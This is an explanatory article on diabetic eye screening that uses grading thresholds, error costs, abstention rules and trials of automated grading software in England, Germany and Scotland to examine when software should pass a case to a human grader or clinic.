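# What diabetic eye screening teaches about when an AI system should hand a case to a human

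## How eye screening works and what a threshold decides

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness. Several countries run national programmes that photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, check for damage, and refer patients who need a specialist. Most of the photographs show little or no damage, so the people who run the programmes have spent some twenty years deciding who should look at which photographs and how bad the damage has to be before a patient goes to hospital. In some countries, software now does part of the checking. This makes eye screening a long-running practical example of the general question of when an artificial intelligence (AI) system should settle a case alone and when it should hand the case to a person.

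England's programme began in 2003 and has about 4 million people on its register, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS provides eye scans closer to home for people with diabetes*. People still do all the grading, so it is easy to see each step that software might take over.

### The disease and its grades

High blood sugar makes the small vessels of the retina bulge, leak or close. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, divides the damage into three stages. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges called microaneurysms form in the vessel walls and may leak a little blood, usually without affecting sight. In pre-proliferative retinopathy, the changes and bleeding are more widespread. In proliferative retinopathy, so many vessels have closed that the retina runs short of blood and grows new vessels. These are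 fragile, bleed easily and can scar and pull the retina loose. Damage can also reach the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp vision. This is called maculopathy, and it can accompany any stage.

Screening looks for diabetic retinopathy early because the disease causes no symptoms until it is advanced (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*). Treatment works best before then. In 2017 about a third of people with diabetes in the UK had some retinopathy, and 12.3% had a form that threatened their sight. *Keeping an eye on diabetes*, in The Ophthalmologist, reports that new certifications of blindness from diabetic eye disease in England fell from 1,334 in 2009/10 to 840 in 2018/19, while certifications from all causes rose. Screening probably contributed to the fall, though treatment also improved over those years.

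English graders give each eye an R grade for retinopathy and an M grade for maculopathy, and the patient's next step depends on the worse eye. Referable retinopathy is disease serious enough that the programme's rules require closer surveillance or referral to hospital. The table lists the grades with sample features from the *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, the official English rules.

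| Grade | What the photographs show | Referable? | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | No | Recall in one or two years |
| R1 | Background retinopathy, such as any microaneurysm | No | Recall in one year |
| R2L | Pre-proliferative, lower risk, such as eight or more blot haemorrhages | Yes | Surveillance clinic |
| R2H | Pre-proliferative, higher risk, such as more than 20 haemorrhages or microaneurysms in every quarter of the retina | Yes | Hospital, routine |
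| R3A | Active proliferative retinopathy, such as new vessels | Yes | Hospital, urgent |
| R3S | Proliferative retinopathy, treated and stable | Yes | Surveillance clinic |
| M0 | No maculopathy | No | The R grade decides |
| M1 | Maculopathy, such as fatty deposits close to the centre of the macula | Yes | Surveillance clinic or hospital |
| U | Photographs too poor to grade | No grade possible | Repeat photographs or examination at a microscope |

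Graders tick the features they see on a form, and fixed rules turn the ticks into a grade. A committee set the line between R1 and R2L, and committees move such lines. A venous loop, which is a kink in a retinal vein, once counted towards referral but now counts only as R1. Written rules also do not remove doubt. Taylor and Widdowson (2015) acknowledge in *The management of grading quality*, the programme's manual for supervising graders, that some decisions will always be equivocal and that the measurements behind an M1 grade are inexact enough to cause disagreements.

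### One patient's photographs

Suppose a man of 58 attends his yearly appointment, which takes about half an hour. He reads letters from a chart, and a screener puts drops in his eyes to widen the pupils. A camera then takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the nerve enters.

A primary grader assesses the pictures first and can close the case alone if they are clear and show no disease. This man's pictures show nine blot haemorrhages in the right eye, so the primary grader gives it R2L. Any set with an R1, R2 or M1 goes to a second grader, who does not see the first grade. The second grader decides that three of the nine haemorrhages are flame-shaped, a kind the rules do not count as blots, and gives the eye R1. Because the two grades differ, an arbitration grader, who can see both, decides between them and chooses R2L. That grade is referable,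 so a referral outcome grader (an eye doctor or a senior grader) makes the final decision and sends the man to a surveillance clinic, which will photograph him every few months. If the arbitration grader had chosen R1, his next screening would have been in a year.

In the flowcharts of NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening*, an image set graded R3 or U skips the second grader and goes directly to the referral outcome grader. Patients with two clear results in a row come back after two years, and everyone else in routine screening comes back after one. In 2017–18 the programme screened 2.23 million people and made 8,782 urgent and 54,893 routine hospital referrals, together just under 3% of the number screened.

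The programme's record-keeping software randomly picks at least 10% of the image sets that the primary grader marks as normal and sends them to the second grader, according to Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening* (2015). The leader of the grading team must investigate every case in this sample where the primary grader missed referable disease. Taylor and Widdowson recommend a larger sample for trainees and for anyone who gives cause for concern. A grader who does badly on the programme's test sets has every case read again until their results improve.

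### Two thresholds

Automated grading software, which British documents call ARIAS, sorts retinal photographs into disease, no disease or ungradable. England does not use it. The UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading when it opened a consultation on the evidence, which ran until August (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye*, 2026). The committee has considered using the software to replace the primary grader or to filter photographs before the primary grader sees them. In either position, a threshold determines which sets of photographs a human will look at, apart from those included in the 10% recheck.

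That threshold is easy to confuse with the programme's threshold for referring patients to a clinic. A filter's threshold is normally set between R0 and R1, so that a human checks any photographs with signs of disease. The referral threshold is higher, between R1 and the referable grades. A patient with two microaneurysms is graded R1, so the software should pass the photographs to a human, but the programme should not refer the patient to a clinic. The claim that a system "over-refers" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which threshold they mean.

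Errors at the two lines also have different consequences. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, argue that a good many false alarms are acceptable from software at the front of the pathway, because human graders can overturn them with some extra reading time. A false alarm at the clinic door takes up a hospital appointment. They also warn about anchoring, the tendency to lean on an answer one has already seen. If graders know that the software found disease, they may find it too, and send on to the hospital false alarms they should have overturned. Hiding the software's result from graders would be the obvious defence. A patient whom the software wrongly clears has no comparable protection, because nine times out of ten nobody looks at the photographs again before the next appointment.

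### Counting errors among 1,000 patients

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people screened have referable retinopathy. The prevalence, or share of people who have the condition, is 5%. An automated grading system scores each person's photographs and flags those above its threshold for the next stage. Sensitivity is the share of the 50 people with referable retinopathy whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of the other 950 whom it clears. The referral rate is the share of all 1,000 whom it flags, rightly or wrongly.

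| | Referable disease, passed on | No referable disease, passed on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, high threshold | 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 90% | 80% | 23.5% |
| Software, low threshold | 49 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 98% | 60% | 42.9% |
| Software at the low threshold, then human graders | 47 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 94% | 98.9% | 5.7% |

Lowering the threshold finds four more patients but also passes on 190 more people who have no referable disease, or about 48 for each extra patient found. That may be acceptable if the next stage is a grader at a screen. If it is a hospital clinic, 429 people in every 1,000 would need an appointment, in a country whose hospitals receive about 30. In the last row of the example, the graders remove nearly all the false alarms but also lose two patients whom the software had found. Neither effect could be predicted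 from the first two rows alone, which shows why Macdonald and colleagues want studies to measure the whole pathway.

The fraction of flagged patients who have referable disease also depends on how common the disease is in the population. At the high threshold, about one in five flagged patients has it. If the same software were used in a population where only 1% had the disease, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the fraction would drop to one in 23.

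The 10% recheck is far better for measuring misses than for preventing them. At the high threshold, the software clears 765 people, five of them wrongly. A random tenth of the 765 will contain none of those five about 59% of the time. Over 100,000 patients there would be 500 such misses, and the recheck would find around 50, provided the second grader spots them. That is plenty for estimating the error rate, but 450 people would still have a false all-clear.

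All these figures depend on a reference standard, the judgement that a study treats as correct when it counts a test's errors. In eye screening, this is commonly the final grade from the human pathway. For most photographs graded normal, that grade is one primary grader's opinion, so if software detects a real microaneurysm that the grader missed, the study counts the detection as an error. A single sensitivity figure also gives a missed R3A the same weight as a missed borderline R2L, although the R3A is much more serious. Macdonald and colleagues therefore ask studies to publish the full grid of software grades against reference grades.

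### Deferral, abstention and the ungradable photograph

Deferral means passing a decision to a human or another system. Abstention means declining to give an answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. Either can happen without the other. A primary grader who marks R2 defers without abstaining, because they give an answer and still pass the case on. If the programme filed its blurred photographs and did nothing more about them, it would be abstaining but not deferring.

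The grade U is an abstention. The rules allow it only when the visible features would not themselves call for a referral, because a bad photograph can prove that new vessels are present but not that they are absent. Under the image-quality guidance of the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme, a grader ticks whatever features are visible, even in a poor set of images. If those features amount to R0, R1 or R3S, the result is U. If they amount to R2, R3A or M1, the referral goes ahead despite the blur.

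The value of an abstention depends on what happens next. In England every U grade goes to the referral outcome grader, who can order new photographs, an examination at a slit lamp (a microscope for looking into the eye) or a hospital visit. NHS England also ranks the grades by how urgently an eye needs action. It places U below R2 and active R3 but above R1M0 and R0M0, so an ungradable eye is treated as more urgent than one known to have mild disease. Graders can still misuse the grade. A grader who rarely uses it may be clearing eyes whose disease is hidden by blur, and Taylor and Widdowson want programmes to watch for ungradable rates that are unusually low as well as unusually high.

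### Four questions about any threshold

Sensitivity and specificity alone cannot show where a threshold belongs. Four further questions decide that, and they apply to software that reads mammograms or flags bank payments as much as to eye screening:

1. Who receives the referred case, and how many cases can they take?
2. What does a miss cost, and would a later check catch it?
3. What does a false referral cost?
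4. How does anyone know the error rate?

In England, the two kinds of receiver are graders and hospital eye clinics. Graders work for the screening programme, which can hire more of them as demand grows. The clinics belong to a separate service with its own budget and a long queue. Ophthalmology accounts for almost a tenth of the NHS waiting list, Healthcare Management reports. Referral capacity, the number of cases the next stage can handle in a given time without a growing queue, is therefore much tighter for the clinics than for graders.

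The next screening can often catch a missed case in time, because retinopathy tends to progress slowly. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme, citing a large American trial from the 1980s, puts the risk of reaching the proliferative stage within a year at 6.2% for mild disease, 11.3% for moderate and 20.7% for moderately severe. Most patients with a missed R2 would therefore still not have reached that stage at their next annual screening. The risk is greater for someone on a two-year recall, and a missed R3A is already dangerous because the abnormal vessels have grown.

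A false referral worries the patient, makes them travel and disrupts their day. It can also harm other patients. Macdonald and colleagues warn that even a small fall in specificity across a national programme can lengthen waiting lists and delay treatment, so a false referral may do the most harm to someone else in the queue who has real disease.

England has several partial sources of information on the error rate besides the recheck. Graders take regular tests, for which the standard is a sensitivity above 85%. The tests use pictures on which three top-ranked graders all agreed, which makes the answer key reliable but presumably leaves out many of the hardest cases. Taylor and Widdowson treat a good score as evidence that a grader knows how to grade, not of how well the grader does on live cases. Programmes also compare their grades with hospital treatment records, since nobody with a non-referable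 result should turn up with symptoms and need treatment within the year. Few patients do, so this check can expose a systematic fault but provides little information about how common misses are.

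## One system at three thresholds in a German clinic

Screening programmes rarely find out how many people with disease they have wrongly cleared. Researchers could count them at Klinikum Karlsburg, a hospital in north-east Germany that specialises in diabetes and heart disease. Between February 2020 and December 2023, staff photographed patients' retinas and graded the pictures with automated software. An ophthalmologist examined each patient through widened pupils within a week, whatever the software's result. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 1,716 patients.

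One of the systems was RetCAD, from the Dutch company Thirona. It scores each eye from 0 (no retinopathy) to 5 (proliferative retinopathy), and a hospital can choose the score at which it refers a patient. The staff photographed the eyes without using drops to widen the pupils, and they got no usable picture for 98 patients. That left 1,618 patients with a RetCAD score, of whom 267 had more than mild retinopathy, which the study counts as referable.

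The researchers compared three thresholds using the same photographs and scores. The first was Thirona's own setting, which refers patients who score 2 or more. The second, 1.02, came from a statistical formula called the Youden index. The researchers chose the third, 0.1, by hand to suit their own patients.

| | Thirona's threshold (2) | Youden threshold (1.02) | Clinic's threshold (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
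| Referable disease, referred | 188 of 267 | 232 of 267 | 250 of 267 |
| Referable disease, missed | 79 | 35 | 17 |
| False referrals | 83 of 1,351 | 234 of 1,351 | 418 of 1,351 |
| Sensitivity | 70.4% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| Specificity | 93.9% | 82.7% | 69.1% |
| Referral rate | 16.7% | 28.8% | 41.3% |
| Share of referred patients with referable disease | 69% | 50% | 37% |

### The price of each extra case

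Moving from Thirona's threshold to the Youden threshold finds 44 more patients with referable disease and refers 151 more without it, or about 3.4 extra false referrals per extra case. Moving on to the clinic's threshold finds another 18 and refers another 184 without disease, or about 10.2 per case. The number of false referrals per case rises because most of the obvious disease already has a high score, and the rest is scattered among many healthy eyes. About two-thirds of all eyes scored 0.1 or less. Referring the 950 patients still below the clinic's threshold would find the last 17 cases, with about 55 false referrals for each.

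Poschkamp and colleagues count 13 missed severe cases at Thirona's threshold of 2, eight at the Youden threshold of 1.02 and two at the clinic's threshold of 0.1. Each reduction in the threshold added about 30 false referrals for every extra severe case it caught. Someone who cares mainly about severe disease has about as much reason to make the second reduction as the first, although the second adds three times as many false referrals per extra case of any kind. The figures for severe disease depend on only five and six patients, so they are a hint at best.

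The figure of 10.2 is also rough. It is based on 18 patients, so chance alone could have put it anywhere between about 6 and 17. The researchers also chose the Youden threshold and their own after seeing the results, then measured both on the same patients, which tends to make a threshold look better than it is. Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee marked the study down for this. They also objected that the reference standard for each patient was a single ophthalmologist's examination, when a panel of experts reading the photographs independently would have been safer. They calculated the counts in the table from the published percentages. The paper gives 80 misses at Thirona's threshold, one more than its percentages imply.

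Thirona's threshold may work better elsewhere. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, tested RetCAD on Polish patients and found 88.0% sensitivity and 94.7% specificity. In Karlsburg, photographs taken through narrow pupils may have missed some of the disease that an examination through wide pupils revealed. Ophthalmologists who graded only the photographs found 78.2% of the referable cases, even after excluding patients whose photographs they could not assess.

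### How bad is a miss?

Whether 10.2 false referrals is too much to pay for one more case depends on how bad a miss is. Let p be the probability that a patient has referable disease. Let C_miss be the cost of clearing someone who has it, and C_false the cost of referring someone who does not, in any common unit. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Referral is the cheaper choice when

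p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) credits the proof to a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false referral. If a miss is as bad as 19 false referrals, the hospital should refer anyone with more than a 5% chance of disease. If the two errors are equally bad, it should refer only those with more than a 50% chance. How bad each error is can also differ between patients, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each patient then has a separate threshold. For example, someone on a two-year recall should presumably have a lower threshold than someone due back in twelve months.

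The rule applies to probabilities, and a RetCAD score is not a probability. The Karlsburg counts allow a rough translation:

| Patient's score | Patients | With referable disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 271 | 188 | 69% |
| Above 1.02 but below 2 | 195 | 44 | 22.6% |
| Above 0.1, up to 1.02 | 202 | 18 | 8.9% |
| 0.1 or less | 950 | 17 | 1.8% |

A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 20 false referrals should refer anyone with a probability above 4.8%, so it should use the clinic's threshold. If it considers a miss only as bad as five false referrals, the cutoff rises to 16.7% and the Youden threshold is the best of the three. If it considers a miss only as bad as two, the cutoff is 33% and Thirona's threshold is best.

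Poschkamp and colleagues say they considered local resources and the number of misses they could accept when setting the clinic's threshold. They do not state how many false referrals they would accept to avoid one miss, but their choice beats the other two thresholds only if a miss is at least as bad as about ten false referrals. That weighting seems easy to defend for a disease that can blind people, at least while the hospital has enough appointments.

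### The same software where disease is rarer

One in six of the Karlsburg patients with photographs had referable disease. They were hospital patients who had had diabetes for almost 17 years on average, and referable disease would be much less common in an ordinary screening programme. The next table applies the same sensitivities and specificities to 1,000 people, 50 of whom (5%) have referable disease.

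| | Referable disease, referred | False referrals | Referral rate | Share of referred patients with referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirona's threshold | 35 of 50 | 58 | 9.4% | 38% |
| Youden threshold | 43 of 50 | 165 | 20.8% | 21% |
| Clinic's threshold | 47 of 50 | 294 | 34.1% | 14% |

The referral rate is lower than in Karlsburg at every threshold, but most referrals are false even at Thirona's threshold, and each extra case found brings nearly four times as many false referrals as in Karlsburg. Moving from Thirona's threshold to the Youden threshold adds about 12.9 false referrals per extra case, and moving from there to the clinic's threshold adds about 38.4.

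A programme that still considers a miss as bad as 20 false referrals should now use the Youden threshold. Referral is still worthwhile only above a 4.8% chance of referable disease, but the same score now implies a lower chance. A patient who scores between 0.1 and 1.02 had an 8.9% chance in Karlsburg but has only about a 2.5% chance here, because there are more healthy people for each sick one with the same score. A hospital that copies a threshold from another population may therefore choose the wrong one, even if the software performs identically in both places.

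The software may miss more disease in people who have had diabetes for only a few years, because their disease is likely to be milder and closer to the line between R1 and R2. Poschkamp and colleagues recommend setting the threshold once, on a representative sample of local patients, before routine use begins.

### The costs hidden in the Youden index

The Youden index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A researcher calculates it at every threshold and picks the one where it is highest. In Karlsburg it is 0.64 at Thirona's threshold, 0.70 at the Youden threshold and 0.63 at the clinic's. Much of its appeal is that researchers can use it without stating how harmful each kind of error is or knowing how common the disease is.

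The index still weights missed cases against false referrals. Lowering the threshold raises the index whenever sensitivity gains more than specificity loses. Sensitivity is a share of the sick people and specificity a share of the healthy people, so the index rises as long as each extra case found adds fewer false referrals than there are healthy people per sick person. In Karlsburg there were 5.1 healthy people per sick person. The first lowering of the threshold added 3.4 false referrals per extra case and the second added 10.2, so the index was highest at the middle threshold. Anyone who used the index there was implicitly treating a miss as equal to 5.1 false referrals.

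Smits (2010) proves this in general in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. Youden wrote that the index treats the two errors as equally undesirable, but Smits shows that this holds only when half the population has the disease. At a prevalence of 5% a miss counts as much as 19 false referrals, and at 1% as much as 99. It is hard to believe that anyone's view of a missed case depends on prevalence in this way. In Smits's example, a cancer doctor would have to regard a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because men get the disease more often.

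Smits allows one defence of the index. A test for a rare disease is often a first screen, where a false alarm only leads to a doctor's visit, so it may be reasonable to weight misses heavily. When the disease is common, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, so false alarms deserve more weight. Smits objects to using the index by default, without checking whether its implicit weighting of misses against false alarms suits the case.

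*Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a generalised index that also accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false referral. It multiplies specificity by a weight, which is the number of healthy people per sick person divided by the number of false referrals considered as bad as one miss. For Karlsburg, if one miss is as bad as 20 false referrals, the weight is about 0.25, and the clinic's threshold scores highest of the three.

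### Patients the software could not grade

The other system in the study was IDx-DR, which US regulators approved in 2018. It reports a disease category with no adjustable score, and it needs two photographs of each eye. Of the 1,618 patients with photographs, 35 lacked the full set. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 438 as too poor to analyse. RetCAD flagged poor photographs for 120 patients but gave a score anyway.

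IDx-DR's sensitivity depends on how the patients it could not grade are counted. For the 1,145 patients it did grade, it had a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 83.0%. Across all 1,716 patients, Poschkamp and colleagues report 52.7% and 56.9%. These lower figures count every patient without a result as a miss if the patient had referable disease and as a false referral if not. No real clinic would make both mistakes, since it either refers such patients or it does not. If it refers them all, as the researchers assume when they estimate workload, IDx-DR misses 18 of the 313 patients with referable disease, a sensitivity of 94.2%. That would require 900 appointments for the 1,716 patients, more than at any of RetCAD's thresholds.

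Leaving these people out can also hide a lot of disease. The study's counts imply that 46 of the 98 patients without a photograph had referable retinopathy, almost half, compared with one in six of the rest. Long-standing diabetes tends to make pupils small and lenses cloudy, which may be why the sickest eyes were the hardest to photograph. Among the 473 patients who had photographs but no IDx-DR result, 84 (18%) had referable disease. That is close to the average, so a missing photograph was a much stronger sign of disease than a rejected one.

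The classic rule for when a system should decline to answer comes from the engineer C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of c, where c is less than a half. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the system should then abstain whenever the probability of disease is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system answers "disease" above 80% and "no disease" below 20%. Between those thresholds, even the more likely answer would be wrong more than 20% of the time, so abstaining has the lower expected penalty. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected penalty for answering reaches the penalty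 for abstaining.

In eye screening, a miss and a false referral carry different penalties, so the range in which the system should abstain is lopsided. It should abstain when p, the probability of disease, lies between c / C_miss and 1 − c / C_false. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a miss, 1 for a false referral, and 0.5 for taking a new set of photographs through widened pupils. The system should ask for new photographs when the probability of disease is between 2.5% and 50%. It can refer people above that range and clear people below it.

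Chow's rule is optimal only if the cost c covers everything that happens after the system abstains, including any mistake by the person who takes the case. If nobody takes it, abstaining on a sick patient does as much harm as a miss. The rule also needs exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls those impossible to get in practice.

IDx-DR abstains when a picture is blurred and then gives no estimate of disease, so it does not follow Chow's rule. Image quality does not determine how certain a diagnosis is, since a blurred picture can still show obvious bleeding and a sharp one can be a borderline case. Poschkamp and colleagues want software to report how certain its diagnosis is as well as how good the picture is.

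### When appointments run out

So far the hospital could refer every patient the cost rule selected. If it has room for only K patients and the rule selects more, its best option with the same scores is to refer the K patients at highest risk. The threshold becomes the K-th highest risk score. It then depends on the number of appointments and the other patients' risk scores, and no longer on how bad a miss is.

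A limit like this implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false referral, though nobody chose that ratio. If the last patient to get an appointment has probability p of disease, the hospital is acting as if a miss were (1 − p) / p times as bad as a false referral. With 271 appointments for the 1,618 Karlsburg patients, the cutoff would be Thirona's threshold. The next group in the ranking had a 22.6% chance of disease, so turning them away makes sense only if a miss is less than about 3.4 times as bad as a false referral. With the same 271 appointments for 1,618 people with a prevalence of 5%, the cutoff would be somewhere between 1.02 and 2, and the implied ratio would be around 13, even though nobody's view of how bad it is to go blind had changed.

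The ratio can change from one day to the next. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of hospital readmissions in which a health worker can take on only the two riskiest patients each day. A patient who would be chosen on a quiet day may be passed over on a busy one, even though their risk is the same.

A limit on places can also change which software is best, because a system that ranks the riskiest people well can then beat one that finds more cases overall. Shifman Abukasis and colleagues give an example with 1,000 people, 100 of them infected with COVID-19, where a miss costs $19 and a false alarm $1. Model A flags 200 people and catches 80 of the infected, so its errors cost $500. Model B flags 80 people and catches 60 of the infected, so its errors cost $780. Without a limit, A is better. But if the hospital has only 100 test kits, it has to pick half of A's 200 people at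 random, because A gives them all the same score. It then catches about 40 of the infected, and the cost rises to $1,200. The hospital can test all 80 people flagged by Model B, so B's cost stays at $780.

Most clinics let a queue form rather than turn patients away at a fixed number, and this makes a false referral more harmful. Suppose a clinic can see ten patients a week. If eight arrive, a false referral wastes a patient's morning and fills a slot that would have been empty. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a week, and after half a year 52 people are waiting, which means a wait of more than five weeks. One more false referral then delays everyone who joins later by a tenth of a week. Over the next 25 weeks, that is 300 people. If a third of them have referable disease, that one referral adds a total of ten weeks to the time that sick patients wait for treatment.

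A correct referral takes up a slot too, so the fair way to include the queue is to charge every referral a price, q, for the delay it causes. The rule becomes

p > (C_false + q) / (C_false + C_miss)

With a penalty of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false referral, the line was at 4.8%. If the queue adds a penalty q of 3 to every referral, the line moves to 19%, and the Youden threshold replaces the clinic's as the best of the three Karlsburg thresholds. But q depends on the length of the queue, which depends on the threshold. One way to handle this is to raise q step by step until the referrals fit the available appointments. Shifman Abukasis and colleagues do something similar when they train software under a limit on how many cases it can select. They keep raising the penalty for a false alarm and retraining until the penalty-based rule selects no more cases than the limit allows.

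A hospital can also add capacity, though the extra places may have greater drawbacks than the ordinary ones. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) consider a hypothetical model for choosing which patients go to an intensive care unit with three free beds. The bed limit reduces the model's potential benefit. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false alarm carries a higher penalty in a converted bed, so the threshold for using one must also be higher.

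## Software as the first grader in Scotland and Singapore

In Karlsburg, every false alarm from a low threshold took up a specialist's time. If a flagged case goes to a grader at a screen instead, a false alarm requires little more than a second look at a photograph. Scotland's national programme has worked this way since 2011, when it began using software called iGradingM to check photographs before its human graders do. The software clears patients whose photographs show no sign of disease, and the graders read everyone else's.

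Scottish screeners take one photograph of each eye, while English screeners take two, and they use drops only when small pupils spoil the picture. In Scotland's own grading terms, "observable" disease means another screening in six months, and "referable" disease means a referral to an eye clinic. When Scotland was choosing its software, people with mild retinopathy or none were screened again after a year.

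### What iGradingM looks for

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen and the local health service developed the software. *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works. The software first finds the optic disc and the centre of the macula to check that the camera was pointing at the right place, then checks that enough small vessels are visible. If either eye fails, the patient's photographs go to a human.

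If both eyes pass, the software searches for microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages, without trying to distinguish between the two. A filter picks out small dark dots and ignores the long dark lines of the vessels. A classifier then uses each dot's size, contrast and position to decide whether it is a real lesion. The developers trained this classifier on only 35 images, in which they had marked 198 lesions. Dirt inside a camera can look just like a microaneurysm, so the software also discards dots that keep appearing at the same spot in one camera's pictures.

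The result is a yes or no for each patient. This version of iGradingM has no detector for new vessels, the most dangerous sign. It depends on eyes with advanced disease nearly always having microaneurysms too.

*Costs and consequences of automated algorithms versus manual grading* (Scotland, McNamee and colleagues, 2010) describes the three levels of human grading that Scotland used at the time. Level-one graders decided only whether the pictures were clear and whether they showed any retinopathy. Level-two graders judged how severe it was, and an ophthalmologist at level three confirmed the referable cases. Because level one was already a separate job, software could take it over without changing anyone else's task.

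Drawing the line there also leaves a margin for error. Patients with mild retinopathy and patients with none got the same appointment a year later, so missing a mild case did not change the patient's care. Worse disease usually comes with more lesions, and the software needs to find only one. If it had a 60% chance of detecting each microaneurysm, it would miss 40% of eyes with one microaneurysm but only about 1% of eyes with five. The 1% figure is optimistic because it assumes each detection is independent, and a dim photograph can hide all five.

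### The trials before 2011

*The efficacy of automated "disease/no disease" grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Philip, Fleming and colleagues, 2007) compared the software with routine graders on 6,722 patients from Grampian, in north-east Scotland. The software found 90.5% of the patients with any retinopathy, and the graders found 86.5%. Among the 330 patients with observable or referable disease, the software found 323 and the graders 327, a difference that could easily be chance. If the software had graded first, graders would not have had to look at 45.7% of patients.

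The Scottish programme then asked for an audit outside the region where the software was developed. Fleming, Goatman and colleagues ran the software on the photographs of 33,535 consecutive patients from Glasgow and Fife whom human graders had already assessed.

| Final grade in the audit | Patients | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 21,503 | 49.6% |
| Mild retinopathy | 7,964 | 83.9% |
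| Observable maculopathy | 387 | 99.2% |
| Referable maculopathy | 1,130 | 97.3% |
| Observable, referable or proliferative retinopathy | 697 | 100% |
| Ungradable | 1,827 | 99.8% |

As the table shows, the software cleared 1,286 patients with mild retinopathy and none of the 697 with more advanced retinopathy. It cleared 12,185 patients in total, which would have cut the number needing a human grader by 36.3%. This was a smaller reduction than in Grampian, possibly because eight of the ten cameras produced artefacts. About four in five of the patients it flagged needed only a routine appointment a year later.

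In 127 cases the software cleared someone whom the programme had referred, recalled early or sent for a slit-lamp examination. A panel of seven senior ophthalmologists regraded these cases. At least five of them agreed with the programme in 37 cases and with the software in 63. They reached no consensus in the other 27, and all seven gave the same grade in only 20 of the 127. The 37 misses confirmed by the panel amount to about one in 900 patients.

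Of those 37 patients, 34 had maculopathy and three had ungradable photographs. The software probably missed the maculopathy because some eyes have fatty deposits near the centre of the macula but no clear microaneurysm. Maculopathy was perhaps the least bad disease to miss. According to *Rates of referable eye disease in the Scottish National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Scotland set up screening mainly to prevent blindness from proliferative disease, and maculopathy would not have justified a programme by itself.

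The audit checked the software only against disease that the human pathway had found, so it could not count patients whom both had missed. Medalytix, the company behind the software, funded the work, and some of the researchers expected that they or their institutions would earn money if Scotland adopted the software.

The developers tried to close the blind spot by adding detectors for fatty deposits and larger haemorrhages. In *The role of haemorrhage and exudate detection in automated grading* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010), the new version combines five measurements into one score:

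D = Σ aᵢ × max(Lᵢ in the left eye, Lᵢ in the right eye)

Each L is either the number of microaneurysms or the software's confidence that some other lesion is present, and each a is a weight learned from training cases. The weights for fatty deposits near the centre of the macula were 5 and 6. The weight for four or more larger haemorrhages was zero, although the software detected them very well. Presumably it had already flagged those eyes from their microaneurysm counts.

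The researchers set the threshold on D by workload, so that the software would clear half of the training patients who had no observable or referable disease, close to the 52% that the older version had cleared. For the same amount of human reading, sensitivity for observable or referable disease rose from 94.9% with the older version to 96.6% with the new one, measured on 7,586 patients from three Scottish centres.

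The software did not flag six patients with proliferative disease, though on review the researchers did not consider these clear errors. The human pathway failed to refer 17 such patients from the same group.

*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011) tested both versions on 8,271 screening episodes from South London, where screeners follow the English method of taking two photographs per eye through widened pupils. Depending on the set-up, the software flagged 98.3% to 99.3% of referable cases, including all 192 with pre-proliferative or proliferative disease. It would have removed 26% to 38% of patients from the graders' workload, and better photographs did not increase that share.

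### What the savings depended on

Scotland, McNamee and colleagues modelled a year of Scottish screening, with 180,000 patients. A level-one reading cost £1.48 by hand and £0.13 by software, and checking the quality of the human readers added £0.18. On those costs alone, the software would save about £275,000. The modelled saving was lower, at £212,695, because the software passed more healthy patients to the more expensive graders at the next levels.

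The software pathway also found 123 fewer referable cases, so the programme would save about £1,700 for each additional case it missed. The model also predicted 297 extra false referrals to hospital, because level-two graders wrongly pass on a small share of the healthy patients they see, and the software sends them many more. The researchers assumed this share would stay the same, but they expected graders to get better at recognising healthy eyes as they saw more of them, which would reduce the number of false referrals. At £65 a visit, the extra referrals would cost about £19,000, less than a tenth of the saving.

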